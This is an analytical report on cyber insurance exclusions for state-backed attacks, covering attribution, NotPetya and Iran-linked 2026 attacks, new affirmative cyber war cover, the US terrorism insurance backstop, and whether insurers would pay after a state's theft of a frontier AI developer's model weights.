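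Tiernan was right that a dispute is a bad time to find out what a policy covers, which is when Merck and its insurers found out. The capital argument is convincing for attacks that could cripple a country. It does not justify a type 1 clause that also excludes a state's theft from one company, because a policy limit already caps the insurer's loss. Lloyd's permits such clauses but does not require them, so clients who object to one should complain to their own insurer.

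### Proving which state did it

All these exclusions apply only if a state was behind the attack, so an insurer must first establish who was responsible. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, a type 3 model clause from January 2023, addresses attribution in one short paragraph.

The insurer must prove that a state used a computer system to carry out the attack, or that somebody did so at the state's direction or under its control. If patriotic hackers attack a foreign bank without instructions from their government, the exclusion does not apply, even if the government approves of the attack.

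The insurer and the client then have to consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available. This could include technical analysis of the malware, reports from security companies or an indictment. It may also include a formal statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. The insurer doesn't need such a statement to refuse a claim if its other evidence is good enough, and the client can dispute a statement that seems badly founded.

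The clause has no rule for cases where the government is still investigating or never reaches a conclusion. An insurer could pay, try to prove with other evidence that the exclusion applies, or delay. Simmons & Simmons suggests a compromise in which the insurer sends its experts and advances the immediate response costs, but reserves the right to refuse the rest of the claim later.

The association's original version, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, from November 2021, was more specific. It made the government's view the "primary but not exclusive factor" in attributing an attack. Until the government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible. This version was also much harsher in requiring that "no loss shall be paid" during that time. If the government took unreasonably long, made no attribution or declared itself unable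 to, the insurer had to use other evidence to prove that a state was responsible.

Ukraine's security service accused Russia within a week of the NotPetya attack in June 2017, but the American and British governments did not do so until February 2018. Under the 2021 wording, an American company's insurer could have inferred in July that Russia was responsible and withheld payment for more than seven months while it waited for Washington. The clause sets no deadline, so it is unclear whether seven months is an "unreasonable length of time". By then the company would have had to pay for new computers and cover weeks of lost sales from its own funds.

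It also matters which government's attribution counts. Both of the association's versions refer to the government of the country where the affected computers are, so a multinational might have a clear attribution for its computers in the United States and none for those in Brazil. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) instead refers to the government of the impaired state. For NotPetya, that would presumably have been Ukraine, which blamed Russia within days but was also in conflict with it.

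Some clauses have no attribution wording. The association publishes a "B" version of each of its 2023 models without the attribution paragraph, and Beazley, Mosaic, AIG and Zurich also have clauses without one. A managing agent that uses such a clause has to explain to Lloyd's how it expects to handle attribution. This seems a weak way to meet the requirement that insurer and client agree on a robust basis for attribution, since the client may never see the explanation.

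Cindy Jordano, a lawyer who represents policyholders, told Cybersecurity Dive that insurers would struggle to prove that secret attacks were state-backed. She may be too optimistic, because civil courts generally ask which account is more likely to be true, a much lower standard than for a criminal conviction. An insurer could probably meet that standard for a well-studied attack such as NotPetya. Jordano's point is stronger for a quiet intrusion that only one company has noticed, because governments and security firms may have published nothing about it.

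### NotPetya under the new clauses

Consider an American company that lost $100 million to NotPetya: $85 million from damage to its computers in the United States, $10 million in Germany and $5 million in Ukraine. It has a cyber policy with one of the new exclusions, and its insurer has proved that Russia was responsible. Ignoring the deductible and the limit, the insurer would owe the following:

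| Exclusion in the policy | If NotPetya was part of a war | If it was not, but it significantly impaired Ukraine | If neither was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Type 2 | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Type 3 | $0 | $95 million | $100 million |
| Type 5 | Probably $0 | Probably $100 million | Probably $100 million |

With a type 1 clause, the insurer only needs to prove that the attack is attributable to a state. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) defines a state attack to include disrupting computers and destroying, removing or copying information, and sets no minimum amount of damage.

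Under the other types, the next issue is whether Russia and Ukraine were at war in June 2017. The association's 2023 clauses define war, declared or not, as armed conflict involving physical force. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, and Ukrainian troops had been fighting Russian-backed separatists in the east since then. Russia denied that its forces were involved, but this denial would not help the American company much, because the definition also includes civil war, rebellion and insurrection.

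The insurer would still have to show that Russia carried out NotPetya "as part of" that war. It would have a good chance of succeeding, since a Russian military intelligence unit had attacked the country that Russia was fighting. The company could reply that nobody had connected the attack to any particular military operation. It could also cite the Merck appeal ruling, which described NotPetya as non-military, though the judges were interpreting an older clause that did not mention cyberattacks. The 2021 wording was slightly easier for insurers because it referred to an attack "in the course of war", which could mean little more than that it happened during the war.

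If the insurer won, it would owe nothing under type 2 or type 3, even for the computers in the United States. The exception in type 3 for computers elsewhere does not apply to war. A type 4 clause would have covered the American and German losses, because neither country was fighting in that war, but syndicates can no longer use that type of clause.

If the insurer lost, it could argue that NotPetya had significantly impaired Ukraine, though reasonable judges could disagree about whether it had. The model clauses require a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defense, or on its functioning through the disruption of an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities. NotPetya disrupted banks, power companies, transport and government offices in Ukraine at the same time. But the Ukrainian state continued to operate, and many services recovered within days. Simmons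 & Simmons points out that nobody has tested how long an impairment must last, and that serious inconvenience falls well short of preventing a country from functioning.

If a court decided that Ukraine had been impaired, the company would get nothing for its American losses under the type 2 model, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, which has no exception for computers in other countries. Under type 3, only the $5 million it lost in Ukraine would be excluded. Dividing the losses between the two countries might be hard, though. If an American factory stopped because a server in Kyiv had failed, the insurer could argue that the factory's lost income resulted from the Ukrainian computer.

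Type 5 clauses vary more, so the answers for them are less certain. Lloyd's says they have the same scope as type 2 or type 3 apart from the threshold, which implies that they exclude attacks carried out as part of a war. Chubb's version, as Jenner & Block summarizes it, applies among other things when a cyberattack leads to a declaration of war, the use of force or certain action by the United Nations Security Council. NotPetya did not start the fighting in Ukraine, and no country responded to it with force. The infrastructure exclusion probably would not apply either, because the company's losses came from its own infected machines. Marsh's version of that exclusion, for example, does not apply when infrastructure under the client's control fails.

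The same malware could therefore cost this company's insurer nothing, $95 million or $100 million, depending on whether Russia and Ukraine were at war, how badly Ukraine suffered and where the company's computers were.

### The conflict with Iran

American and Israeli forces began a military campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 11, a group called Handala attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. According to Mula's *Iran, Cyber War and Your Policy*, the attackers gained access to powerful administrator accounts for Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their laptops and phones. They then sent every device in the system a command normally used to erase lost or stolen devices. Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 devices and taken 50 terabytes of data, and called the attack retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school.

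Partial attribution came far sooner than it had for NotPetya. On March 19 the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites from Iran's intelligence ministry, and that the ministry had used one of them to claim credit for the attack. According to Insurance Journal, the department considers Handala a public persona of a hacking unit under that ministry. But Araullo wrote four days later that the American government had issued no formal determination. Announcing that a ministry claimed credit for an attack falls short of finding that it carried out the attack. An insurer using the 2023 clause could still rely on the announcement as evidence, but the client might have more to argue about under a clause that gives special weight to official attribution.

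The harder issue would be whether the attack was part of the war. The exclusion for war doesn't require major harm to a state, though Araullo and Rosanes both describe the Lloyd's market's most common wording mainly in those terms, which might suggest that Stryker's losses were too small to be excluded. If Iran wiped the computers of an American defense supplier as part of its war with the United States, a type 2 or type 3 clause would exclude the loss even if the attack did the country little harm. Mula thinks courts may have to decide whether retaliation by a state-linked group counts as part of a war, and whether the state directed it.

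Mula also suggests that an American hospital dependent on Stryker might be able to claim because its computers were not in Iran, "the impacted state". This looks like a mistake, because the impacted state is the one that the cyberattack harms, and this attack harmed an American company.

Stryker does not appear to have a cyber policy, according to Haynes Boone's *Repko in Healthcare Info Security* (2026), so it may never test these exclusions. Its customers might test them, if their insurance covers business they lose when a supplier fails.

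The attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 raise the same issue on a smaller scale. *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate* (Snape, 2026) reports incidents in at least seven states, affecting more than 30 community systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. Several utilities switched to manual operation, and officials said the drinking water remained safe. As of early August, investigators suspected Iran but had not definitively blamed it. Water supply is an essential service, but this level of disruption would probably not count as significant impairment. But if Iran was responsible and the attacks were part of the war, a small town's insurer could refuse to pay for a few damaged controllers.

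No court seems to have ruled on any of the new clauses, and no insurer is publicly known to have refused a claim under one. Simmons & Simmons called them "largely untested" in March 2026 and expected disputes. The firm also thought an English court might well have decided Merck's case differently, so a ruling in one country might not settle the matter in another. The lack of public disputes is only weak evidence that the clauses work smoothly, since insurers and clients often settle in private.

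### The victim's defenses

An insurer that applies one of these exclusions has to find out who attacked, whether there was a war, how much damage a country suffered and, in some cases, where the computers were. How well the client had protected itself doesn't affect whether the exclusion applies. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* describes this as a shift from "controls" to "context".

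The attack on Stryker is an example of what this leaves out. Before selling a policy to a company like Stryker, an underwriter could have asked how many people were able to erase every device at once, how they logged in and whether a second person had to approve the command. Those are sensible questions about a weakness that a state later exploited. But if the attack was part of a war, the insurer would owe nothing, regardless of the answers.

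The type of exclusion therefore affects how much reason an insurer has to find out whether a client could stop a state attack. Under type 1, the insurer will not pay for any attack it can prove was state-backed, so it gains little from finding out, except where the same defenses would also stop criminals. Under types 2, 3 and 5, it can still lose money when a state attacks one company in peacetime.

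## What does the new cyber war cover show?

Since May 2025, a few London insurers have started selling back some of the cover that the new exclusions removed. They call it affirmative cover, meaning insurance that expressly promises to pay for a named risk. These products show that some underwriters are willing to price the risk of state-backed attacks. They are much weaker evidence that underwriters can tell which companies would withstand one, because the payout limits are small and no insurer has announced a special test of its clients' defenses.

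### The policies on sale

Lloyd's encouraged insurers to develop this kind of cover, and in her May 2024 bulletin Turk offered to help syndicates that wanted to replace non-compliant clauses with affirmative cover. Markel (2025), an American insurance group with a cyber team in London, announced its product a year later. Canopius (2026), another London insurer, launched a broader one on April 27, 2026. Musselwhite (2026) reports in *Antares backs affirmative cyber war cover for US essential-services providers* that Antares, which runs a Lloyd's syndicate, is backing a third product, for American utilities.

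| | Markel, May 2025 | Canopius, April 2026 | Antares, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Indirect losses from a war, declared or not | A state-sponsored attack that is part of a physical war or causes widespread disruption across a country | Hostile action by a state or a group it backs |
| Limit for each client | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million | A fixed total, amount undisclosed |
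| Who can buy it | Large companies that already have a cyber policy from any insurer | Companies whose primary cyber policy Canopius leads | American providers of power, water, gas and other essential services |
| Price | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Extra security conditions | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Markel's cover is for bystanders to a war. If one of the warring countries released malware that spread to a carmaker in a third country, the carmaker's ordinary policy might exclude the loss, and Markel's would then pay up to $5 million of it. Markel aimed the product partly at clients that were losing their type 4 clauses, which had covered such losses until Lloyd's banned them.

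The Canopius triggers closely match what Lloyd's requires syndicates to exclude. According to Canopius' product page, *Cyber War Insurance*, the policy pays for the same kinds of loss as the client's ordinary Canopius policy. The $10 million limit is low for a large company, at less than 1% of what Merck lost to NotPetya.

Antares takes part through a lineslip, an arrangement in which several insurers agree in advance to share risks that one or two of them accept on behalf of the group. The lineslip has a fixed limit for each client and another for all clients combined.

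Markel called its product "first-of-its-kind". A year later, the broker Miller's *News & Insights* announced that Miller had placed the first affirmative cyber war policy in the Lloyd's market. Intelligent Insurer's *Miller places first affirmative cyber war policy* described the same policy more narrowly as the first under Canopius's open market program, so Miller had sold a Canopius policy rather than created a new product. Markel's and Miller's claims could both be true, because Markel was launching a product for indirect losses under its own name and with its own money, whereas Miller was announcing a sale at Lloyd's.

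The new products differ from type 4 clauses in offering separate cover with its own limit and price. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback*, from August 2026, exaggerates the change by saying that cyber policies had excluded state-backed attacks for three years, because most types of exclusion left many peacetime attacks covered.

The four announcements may reflect the independent views of only two insurers on the risk, because Miller's client bought a Canopius policy and Canopius helped to develop the Antares wording.

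### How affirmative cover affects attribution disputes

Under an exclusion, the insurer saves money if it can prove that a state was responsible, so the client has a reason to dispute the evidence. If the client also has war cover, the same finding can entitle the client to a payment. Nick Lang, who heads cyber underwriting at Antares, told Musselwhite that the difficulty of attribution had left clients with "real coverage uncertainty". The new wording is meant to make it less likely that payment will depend on a dispute over attribution.

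It can do this without making attackers any easier to identify, because the client has cover whichever way the dispute goes. Suppose a company has an ordinary cyber policy with a $50 million limit, which excludes attacks that are part of a war, and a war policy with a $10 million limit. Ignoring retentions, it would receive:

| Loss | If the attack was not part of a war | If it was | Amount that depends on the answer |
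|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8 million | $8 million | $0 |
| $40 million | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million |

For the smaller loss, nobody has any reason to argue about who attacked. For the larger one, the ordinary insurer could save $40 million by proving that the attack was part of a war, so the company could still end up in court.

The arrangement works best if one insurer is responsible for both policies. Canopius sells war cover only to companies whose primary policy it leads, which makes it less likely that a claim will be rejected under both. Markel will sell its cover alongside another insurer's policy. The other insurer could then argue that an attack was part of a war while Markel argued that it was not. The client might have to prove to Markel that the attack was part of a war after denying this to the other insurer.

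### What the price and the limit would reveal

Even if these insurers published their prices, it would be hard to work out what they thought of a client's security. For war cover, the expected loss is roughly:

expected loss = chance of a triggering attack × chance it reaches the client × chance the client's defenses fail × average payment

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an attack serious enough to trigger the policy, a 20% chance that it reaches a particular client and a 50% chance that the client's defenses then fail. If every successful attack uses up a $10 million limit, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A client whose defenses are half as likely to fail would have an expected loss of $50,000. But if the underwriter thinks the chance of a triggering attack is 20% rather than 10%, the expected loss for that better-defended client is also $100,000.

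Two underwriters could agree about a company's security and still quote very different prices because they disagree about the likelihood of war. A company's premium could also double after a diplomatic crisis even if its security had not changed.

Limits are even weaker evidence of security. Markel has set aside a fixed total for its war cover. If that total were $50 million, Markel could sell ten policies at the full $5 million limit, and the worst possible war would cost it $50 million in claims. This is a sensible way to control accumulation risk, but Markel could set both the total and the limit without examining any client's network.

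Insurers may also be entering this market because money for cyber risks is plentiful. American Academy of Actuaries (2026), a letter to the Treasury from the actuaries' professional association, reports that the supply of cyber reinsurance is growing faster than insurers' demand. In January 2026, the risk-adjusted price of reinsurance for losses above an agreed amount fell by 32%. Falling prices give insurers good reason to look for something new to sell. This is only a guess about their motives, but it would explain why they launched the cover even if underwriters have become no better at judging security.

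### Do these insurers assess defenses differently?

Canopius is the insurer most likely to judge whether an AI developer could withstand a state attack. It underwrites each war policy individually and says it offers the cover on "a selective and considered basis". It must also lead the client's ordinary cyber policy, so it should have assessed the company itself.

However, Canopius doesn't describe any additional security questions, tests or minimum controls for war cover. It suggests the product for companies in geopolitically exposed sectors and for those that depend heavily on digital infrastructure or industrial control systems. Those companies have more reason to want the cover but don't necessarily have better defenses. Antares similarly explains its choice of utilities by their "clear and demonstrable need" for protection. Attackers disrupted dozens of American water systems in summer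 2026, so a utility's eligibility for the Antares cover is little evidence of strong security.

An underwriter might ask a utility whether it could keep running with its network disconnected, or what it would do if a foreign intelligence service had already got in. The answers would show more about how well it could withstand a state attack than the usual form does. Insurers don't usually publish everything they ask applicants, but there is no public evidence that Markel, Canopius or Antares asks these questions, or that companies with better answers pay less.

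Ordinary underwriting questions may be good enough for the bystander losses that Markel covers. As with Merck, they could help an underwriter spot the weak internal barriers that let malware like NotPetya spread, but they would reveal little about whether the client could keep out a state that had targeted it. The Canopius triggers also require a physical war or widespread disruption, but a state's theft of one company's files in peacetime would usually involve neither.

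### What the American terrorism program would pay

Some governments agree to pay part of the losses that private insurers cannot or will not bear, an arrangement called a backstop. The United States created one for terrorism in 2002, after insurers responded to the September 11 attacks by excluding terrorism from commercial policies. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers must offer terrorism cover in many kinds of commercial insurance, and the government reimburses part of their losses from a very large attack. Most American cyber insurance falls within the program.

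The government pays only if the Secretary of the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism. U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

- The act was violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure.
- It caused damage in the United States, with a few exceptions for ships, aircraft and diplomatic missions.
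- One or more individuals committed it to coerce American civilians, or to influence the government by coercion.
- It caused at least $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses.
- It was not part of a war declared by Congress, except where workers' compensation is concerned.

No Secretary has ever certified any attack. NotPetya would probably have failed the coercion test, because its creators seem to have been attacking Ukraine, not trying to change American policy. A spy's secret theft of a company's files would fail more clearly, since nobody can be coerced by something they don't know about. An attack in retaliation for American military action, like the one on Stryker, would be more likely to pass.

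The program's coverage is less clear when the attacker works for a state. The American Academy of Actuaries says the program requires a public finding that "nongovernmental terrorists" caused the event. The conditions the Treasury lists refer to individuals but do not expressly exclude those acting for a government. An insurer therefore cannot count on reimbursement for a state-backed attack, even one that meets all the other conditions.

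For a certified attack, the insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the program covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the whole industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in eligible premiums and owes its clients $700 million. The insurer pays the first $200 million and the government pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million, so the insurer pays $300 million in total. The program stops paying once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year.

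Exclusions can leave the government with nothing to reimburse. If the same insurer's exclusions for state-backed attacks removed $500 million of the $700 million, its insured losses would only equal its $200 million deductible. The government would pay nothing, and the clients would bear the other $500 million. Affirmative cover would insure some of those excluded losses, but policies with limits of $5 million or $10 million would add little compared with the deductible.

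The program also excludes professional liability insurance. The actuaries point out that many technology companies buy a policy that covers both cyber losses and professional mistakes, which could put them outside the program. A frontier developer that sells its models to other businesses might well have such a policy.

For its 2026 review, the U.S. Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical physical and digital attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. Their cyber losses came to about $12.9 billion, roughly eight times the losses from damaged property and injured workers. The government would initially pay about $4.4 billion of that, then recover 140% of its spending through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. Treasury presented the attack as terrorism from the start, so the exercise shows how the costs would be divided, but not whether a real attack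 by a state would qualify as terrorism.

### Where the Treasury's review stands

In a March 2026 request for comments titled *2026 Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, the U.S. Treasury asked whether to change the program for cyber losses. The changes could include adjusting the kinds of insurance covered, the insurer's deductible and the government's share.

Treasury received 18 responses. Most of those who commented on cyber losses supported the existing cover for attacks certified as terrorism, but they disagreed about whether the government should do more. FDD, a Washington think tank, proposed a separate federal reinsurance program for cyber losses. It argued the terrorism program does not suit cyber risk and that private reinsurers cannot fill the gap. AEGIS, which insures utilities, also wanted a separate backstop. The association of state insurance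 regulators said cyber insurance does not have the widespread shortage that terrorism insurance had after 2001.

The falling reinsurance prices mostly concern policies that already exclude the worst state attacks, so they do little to contradict FDD. Reinsurers can be eager to cover ransomware and still refuse to cover a cyberwar. The broker Aon told Treasury that policies increasingly exclude war and attacks that impair a state, or tightly limit cover for them.

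The actuaries proposed a narrower reform to let the government reimburse insurers for a cyberattack without first identifying the attacker. This would help victims get paid sooner. It would also raise the question of which attacks should qualify, because eligibility currently depends on the attacker's purpose, which is hard to establish without knowing who the attacker is.

Treasury finished its review in June 2026. It found the program generally effective and called for further evaluation of catastrophic cyber risk, but did not recommend a new backstop. The program expires at the end of 2027. By June, a House committee had voted 51 to 2 for a bill that would extend it to the end of 2034 and make some changes to certification, but not to how insurers and the government share losses. A Senate bill would extend the program to the same date and change nothing else.

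Other countries have similar difficulties. In March 2026, an international forum of government-backed terrorism insurance programs held a joint exercise on attribution, cross-border attacks and the overlap between terrorism and cyber risk.

### Would a backstop make insurers inspect less?

A government backstop can weaken an insurer's reason to check its clients' security. Suppose a $300,000 inspection would lead to improvements that cut the insurer's expected claims by $1 million. Without the backstop, the inspection is worth paying for. But if all the avoided claims would have been above the insurer's deductible, where the government pays 80%, the insurer saves only $200,000 and loses money on the inspection.

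The existing terrorism program probably does little to reduce large insurers' incentive to inspect the companies they cover, because the insurers' deductibles are so high. For 2026, Treasury puts the industry's combined deductibles, averaged over three years, at $58.7 billion. An insurer with a $200 million deductible would bear the whole cost of a typical claim from one company.

The incentive could be much weaker for a company's own captive insurer, which may have little premium income. Suppose a developer's captive earns $10 million in eligible premiums and insures the developer for $100 million. Its deductible would be $2 million. If a certified attack used up the limit and the industry's total losses were large enough, the government would pay 80% of the remaining $98 million, or $78.4 million. In the Ashburn exercise, the government's share of cyber losses was about 48% for captives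 and 24% for large American insurers.

A backstop could also give insurers more reason to inspect. If a government program persuaded an insurer with a type 1 exclusion to cover state-backed attacks and keep 20% of the losses, the insurer would have some reason to check whether its clients could stop such attacks. The effect therefore depends on whether insurers would otherwise have covered state attacks in full or excluded them.

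The government could also require an independent inspection before it agreed to share a client's losses, or charge insurers less for well-defended clients. The terrorism program's surcharges, by contrast, would apply after an attack to commercial policies across the covered kinds of insurance, even those of companies that had declined terrorism cover.

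## Would a policy pay if a state stole a developer's model weights?

An ordinary cyber policy would probably pay to investigate the theft and to settle some customers' claims. It would probably not pay for the lost value of the weights, which is likely to be the developer's largest loss. If the policy has a type 1 exclusion, which removes cover for every state-backed attack, the insurer could refuse to pay even for the investigation.

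These answers are predictions based on the usual wording of cyber policies. No frontier developer appears to have published its policy, and no court seems to have ruled on a claim of this kind.

### A year between theft and discovery

Suppose that in March 2027 a foreign intelligence service breaks into an American frontier developer and copies the weights of its best model. The intruders damage nothing, and the developer's products keep working. In March 2028 the developer finds traces of the intrusion while replacing old servers.

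By the time the developer discovers the theft in 2028, it has renewed its insurance. A cyber policy normally runs for a year and covers attacks that the client discovers, or claims that others make against it, during that year. The 2028 policy and its exclusions would therefore apply, even if a different insurer had covered the developer in 2027. If the insurer had replaced a type 3 clause with a type 1 clause in January 2028, the developer would have lost its cover for state espionage after the theft but before discovering it.

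Changing insurers can leave a worse gap. Some policies have a retroactive date and exclude any attack that began before it. If the new insurer set that date at January 1, 2028, its policy would not cover the 2027 theft. The old policy would not cover it either, because the developer found the theft after that policy expired.

The developer must also have answered the insurer's questions honestly at renewal. If nobody there knew of the theft, "no known incidents" was a true answer. But if an engineer had reported strange traffic before the renewal and a manager had closed the report without looking into it, the insurer could argue that the developer knew enough to mention it.

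### What the theft would cost

The amounts below are invented. The last column gives the usual position under a cyber policy, though a large client can negotiate different terms.

| Loss | Amount | Does a cyber policy usually cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the theft, removing the intruders, legal advice | $40 million | Yes |
| Income lost during an outage | $0 | Yes, but there was no outage |
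| Lost commercial value of the weights | $2 billion | No |
| Claims by customers and business partners | $60 million | Often, at least in part |
| Harm that the stolen model later does to the public | $500 million | Mostly no, and only if victims can hold the developer liable |

Suppose the policy has a $200 million limit and a $10 million retention. If the insurer accepts all of the response costs and customers' claims but nothing else, it pays $90 million, about 3.5% of the $2.6 billion total. The limit does not reduce the payment, because more than half of the $200 million is unused.

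The developer should have little trouble claiming for the investigation, which is the cost cyber policies cover best. The investigation could be expensive, because specialists would have to reconstruct a year of activity from whatever records survive. But insurers usually refuse to pay for improving a client's systems. If the developer then moved its weights to an isolated network, it would have to pay for the move itself, even though the move would do more to prevent another theft than anything the insurer had paid for.

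Cover for lost income depends on an interruption. Some policies also pay if the client shuts down its own systems to limit the damage, so the developer might recover something if it took its service offline for a few days to hunt for intruders. It would have a much weaker claim if customers left over the following year because a foreign company was selling a suspiciously similar model at half the price, since the developer's own systems would have kept running. Some policies pay for business lost through bad publicity after an attack, but usually only for a limited period.

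### Why insurers leave out the value of secrets

Cyber policies typically pay to restore or recreate data that an attack destroyed. They commonly exclude the data's market value, including the value of trade secrets and lost market share. A theft of weights leaves the developer's copy intact, so there is nothing to restore, and the remaining loss is what these policies commonly exclude.

Insurers have understandable reasons to avoid covering the value of stolen weights. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk easier to insure, including that the insurer can estimate its probability and severity and that the client cannot gain by causing the loss. The paper does not apply these conditions to stolen weights, but the severity of such a loss is hard to estimate. Although the developer can still sell its model, it has lost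 an advantage over whoever has the copy. The size of that advantage depends on what the thief does and how soon other companies would have caught up.

Training cost is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor measure of the loss. A model that cost $200 million to train might have earned billions or been obsolete within six months. In this case the insurer would also point out that the model is now more than a year old. That would be a reasonable point about its value in 2028, but the stolen weights may have been worth a great deal to a rival in 2027.

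An insurer could avoid the valuation problem by agreeing on a fixed payment in advance, as insurers do for paintings. But a developer might then insure an aging model for more than it was worth and guard it less carefully. The $100 million cover for weight theft priced earlier would have to be a special arrangement of this kind, because an ordinary cyber policy does not promise such a payment.

The phrase "intellectual property cover" can also be misleading. Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC, two London insurance businesses, offer cover for intellectual property disputes that extends to AI, but it mainly helps a company defend itself against accusations of copying. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that infringement was one of the two threats that insurers claimed to cover in the most products. A developer could therefore be well insured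 against infringement claims but have no cover if a state stole its model weights. Some specialist policies do help owners pay to sue infringers, but a lawsuit against a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to recover much.

### Claims from other people

Customers could sue if the intruders also reached their confidential data, and cyber policies often cover such claims. If the intruders took only the weights, most customers would have little reason to sue, unless the model could reproduce private training data or the developer had trained a version on a particular customer's documents.

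A developer can also owe customers money under its contracts. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. AI companies mainly use indemnities to reassure customers about copyright claims over a model's outputs. If a developer's indemnities also covered security failures, it might owe more than its insurer would pay, because policies often exclude liability a company takes on only by contract.

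Shareholders might also sue, claiming that the directors had exaggerated how safe the weights were. The developer would turn to its directors' and officers' policy, which covers claims against a company's leaders. A separate group of underwriters usually writes that policy, and they may have asked more about the company's finances than about its network.

Harm to the public is the most serious loss and the least likely to be insured. If the state used the stolen model to attack American hospitals, the hospitals would find it hard to sue a foreign government, so they might sue the developer for guarding the weights carelessly. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their losses, even though the state deliberately attacked them. If they failed, neither the developer nor its insurer would owe them anything. They would then have to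 rely on their own insurance, which might also exclude state-backed attacks.

Even if the hospitals won, the developer's insurance could have a gap. Cyber policies commonly exclude physical injury and damage to buildings or machines. General liability policies cover those, but some now exclude them when generative AI is the cause, so an injured patient's claim could fall under neither policy. The law firm Fenwick's guide for policyholders, *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, calls this "gap risk" and says that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy without regard to the others.

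### Applying the state-backed attack exclusions

So far the developer has a claim for $90 million, which the insurer can try to reduce by proving that a state was responsible. In the table, the two countries are assumed not to be at war, and all the losses are assumed to have happened in the United States.

| Exclusion in the policy | The insurer cannot prove a state did it | It can, but the theft did not significantly impair the United States | It can, and the theft did |
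|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | $90 million | $0 | $0 |
| Type 2 | $90 million | $90 million | $0 |
| Type 3 | $90 million | $90 million | $0 |
| Type 5 | $90 million | Probably $90 million | Probably $90 million |

All of these figures are inferences from the model clauses. The type 1 result is the best supported, because the Lloyd's Market Association's model clause expressly counts copying information as a state attack. The insurer would have difficulty proving that a state was responsible, because many of the relevant records may be gone a year after a careful theft. The insurer is therefore more likely to have to pay if the spies hid their tracks well.

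Type 2 and type 3 clauses normally leave peacetime espionage covered. The type 5 tests concern a military response and widespread damage to infrastructure, so they are poorly suited to a silent theft. But if the two countries were at war, an insurer with a type 2 or type 3 clause could reject the whole claim by showing that the theft was part of the war.

The disputed cases would be in the last column. The model clauses apply when an attack has a major detrimental impact on a state's security or defense, and the theft of a frontier model is one of the few thefts from a single company that might qualify. An insurer could argue that the model finds software flaws and writes working attacks, that American agencies relied on having such a model before their rivals did, and that they no longer have that lead.

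The developer could reply that every American agency has the same tools it had before the theft, and that the country is weaker only relative to a rival that has grown stronger. The developer could also ask the insurer to identify an impact that has already happened, since most of the harm might still be in the future in March 2028. The developer seems to have the better argument for most models, partly because the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. But the insurer would have a good chance of winning if the model had given the government a real military advantage.

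To collect on the policy, the developer might have to argue that losing its most powerful model did no great damage to national security. An insurer's lawyer would check that claim against what the company had told others. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for a planned share sale warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A general warning does not prove that one theft impaired a country, but it would make it harder for the developer to describe the stolen model as an ordinary product.

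A developer can avoid most of this argument by asking for a clause, such as one of Zurich's, that preserves cover when an attack affects only the insured company. It has more reason to want this clause than almost any other client. The clause might not help if the intruders entered through a shared supplier, because the insurer could then say that the attack had affected other companies too.

### What insurers exclude when they exclude AI

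Most insurance exclusions that mention AI concern liability for what a model produces or does, such as a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice. Theft of weights is a different kind of loss because it comes from a break-in. It would raise much the same insurance questions as the theft of a jet engine design.

Leung and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary cyber wording fits an attack in which intruders steal passwords, move through a network and copy data, even if an AI model was involved. Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks, at least for now, because many insurers treat these risks as a new form of familiar ones such as unauthorized access.

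*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND (September 2026), examines what insurers have done about AI losses, using policy forms that insurers filed with American state regulators and records of lawsuits and incidents. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes the three positions that Romanosky and Robinson found. An insurer can take one position in its cyber policies and another in its liability policies.

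Some insurers exclude AI losses. Since January 2026, they have been able to add optional clauses from Verisk, a company that writes standard insurance forms. With these clauses, a general liability policy no longer covers injury, property damage or harms such as defamation when generative AI caused them. Verisk's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for specialty policies. It applies to using, developing and deploying AI, and even to a company's public statements about AI.

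The Verisk clauses would make no difference to the developer's own losses from the theft, because general liability policies pay for harm to others. They could matter if the stolen model later injured somebody. Berkley's exclusion could matter sooner, if shareholders sued because the directors had called the weights secure. An insurer with that wording could argue that the suit arose from developing AI or from statements about it. This is again an inference, and a frontier developer with a competent broker would be unlikely to buy a policy that excluded its entire business.

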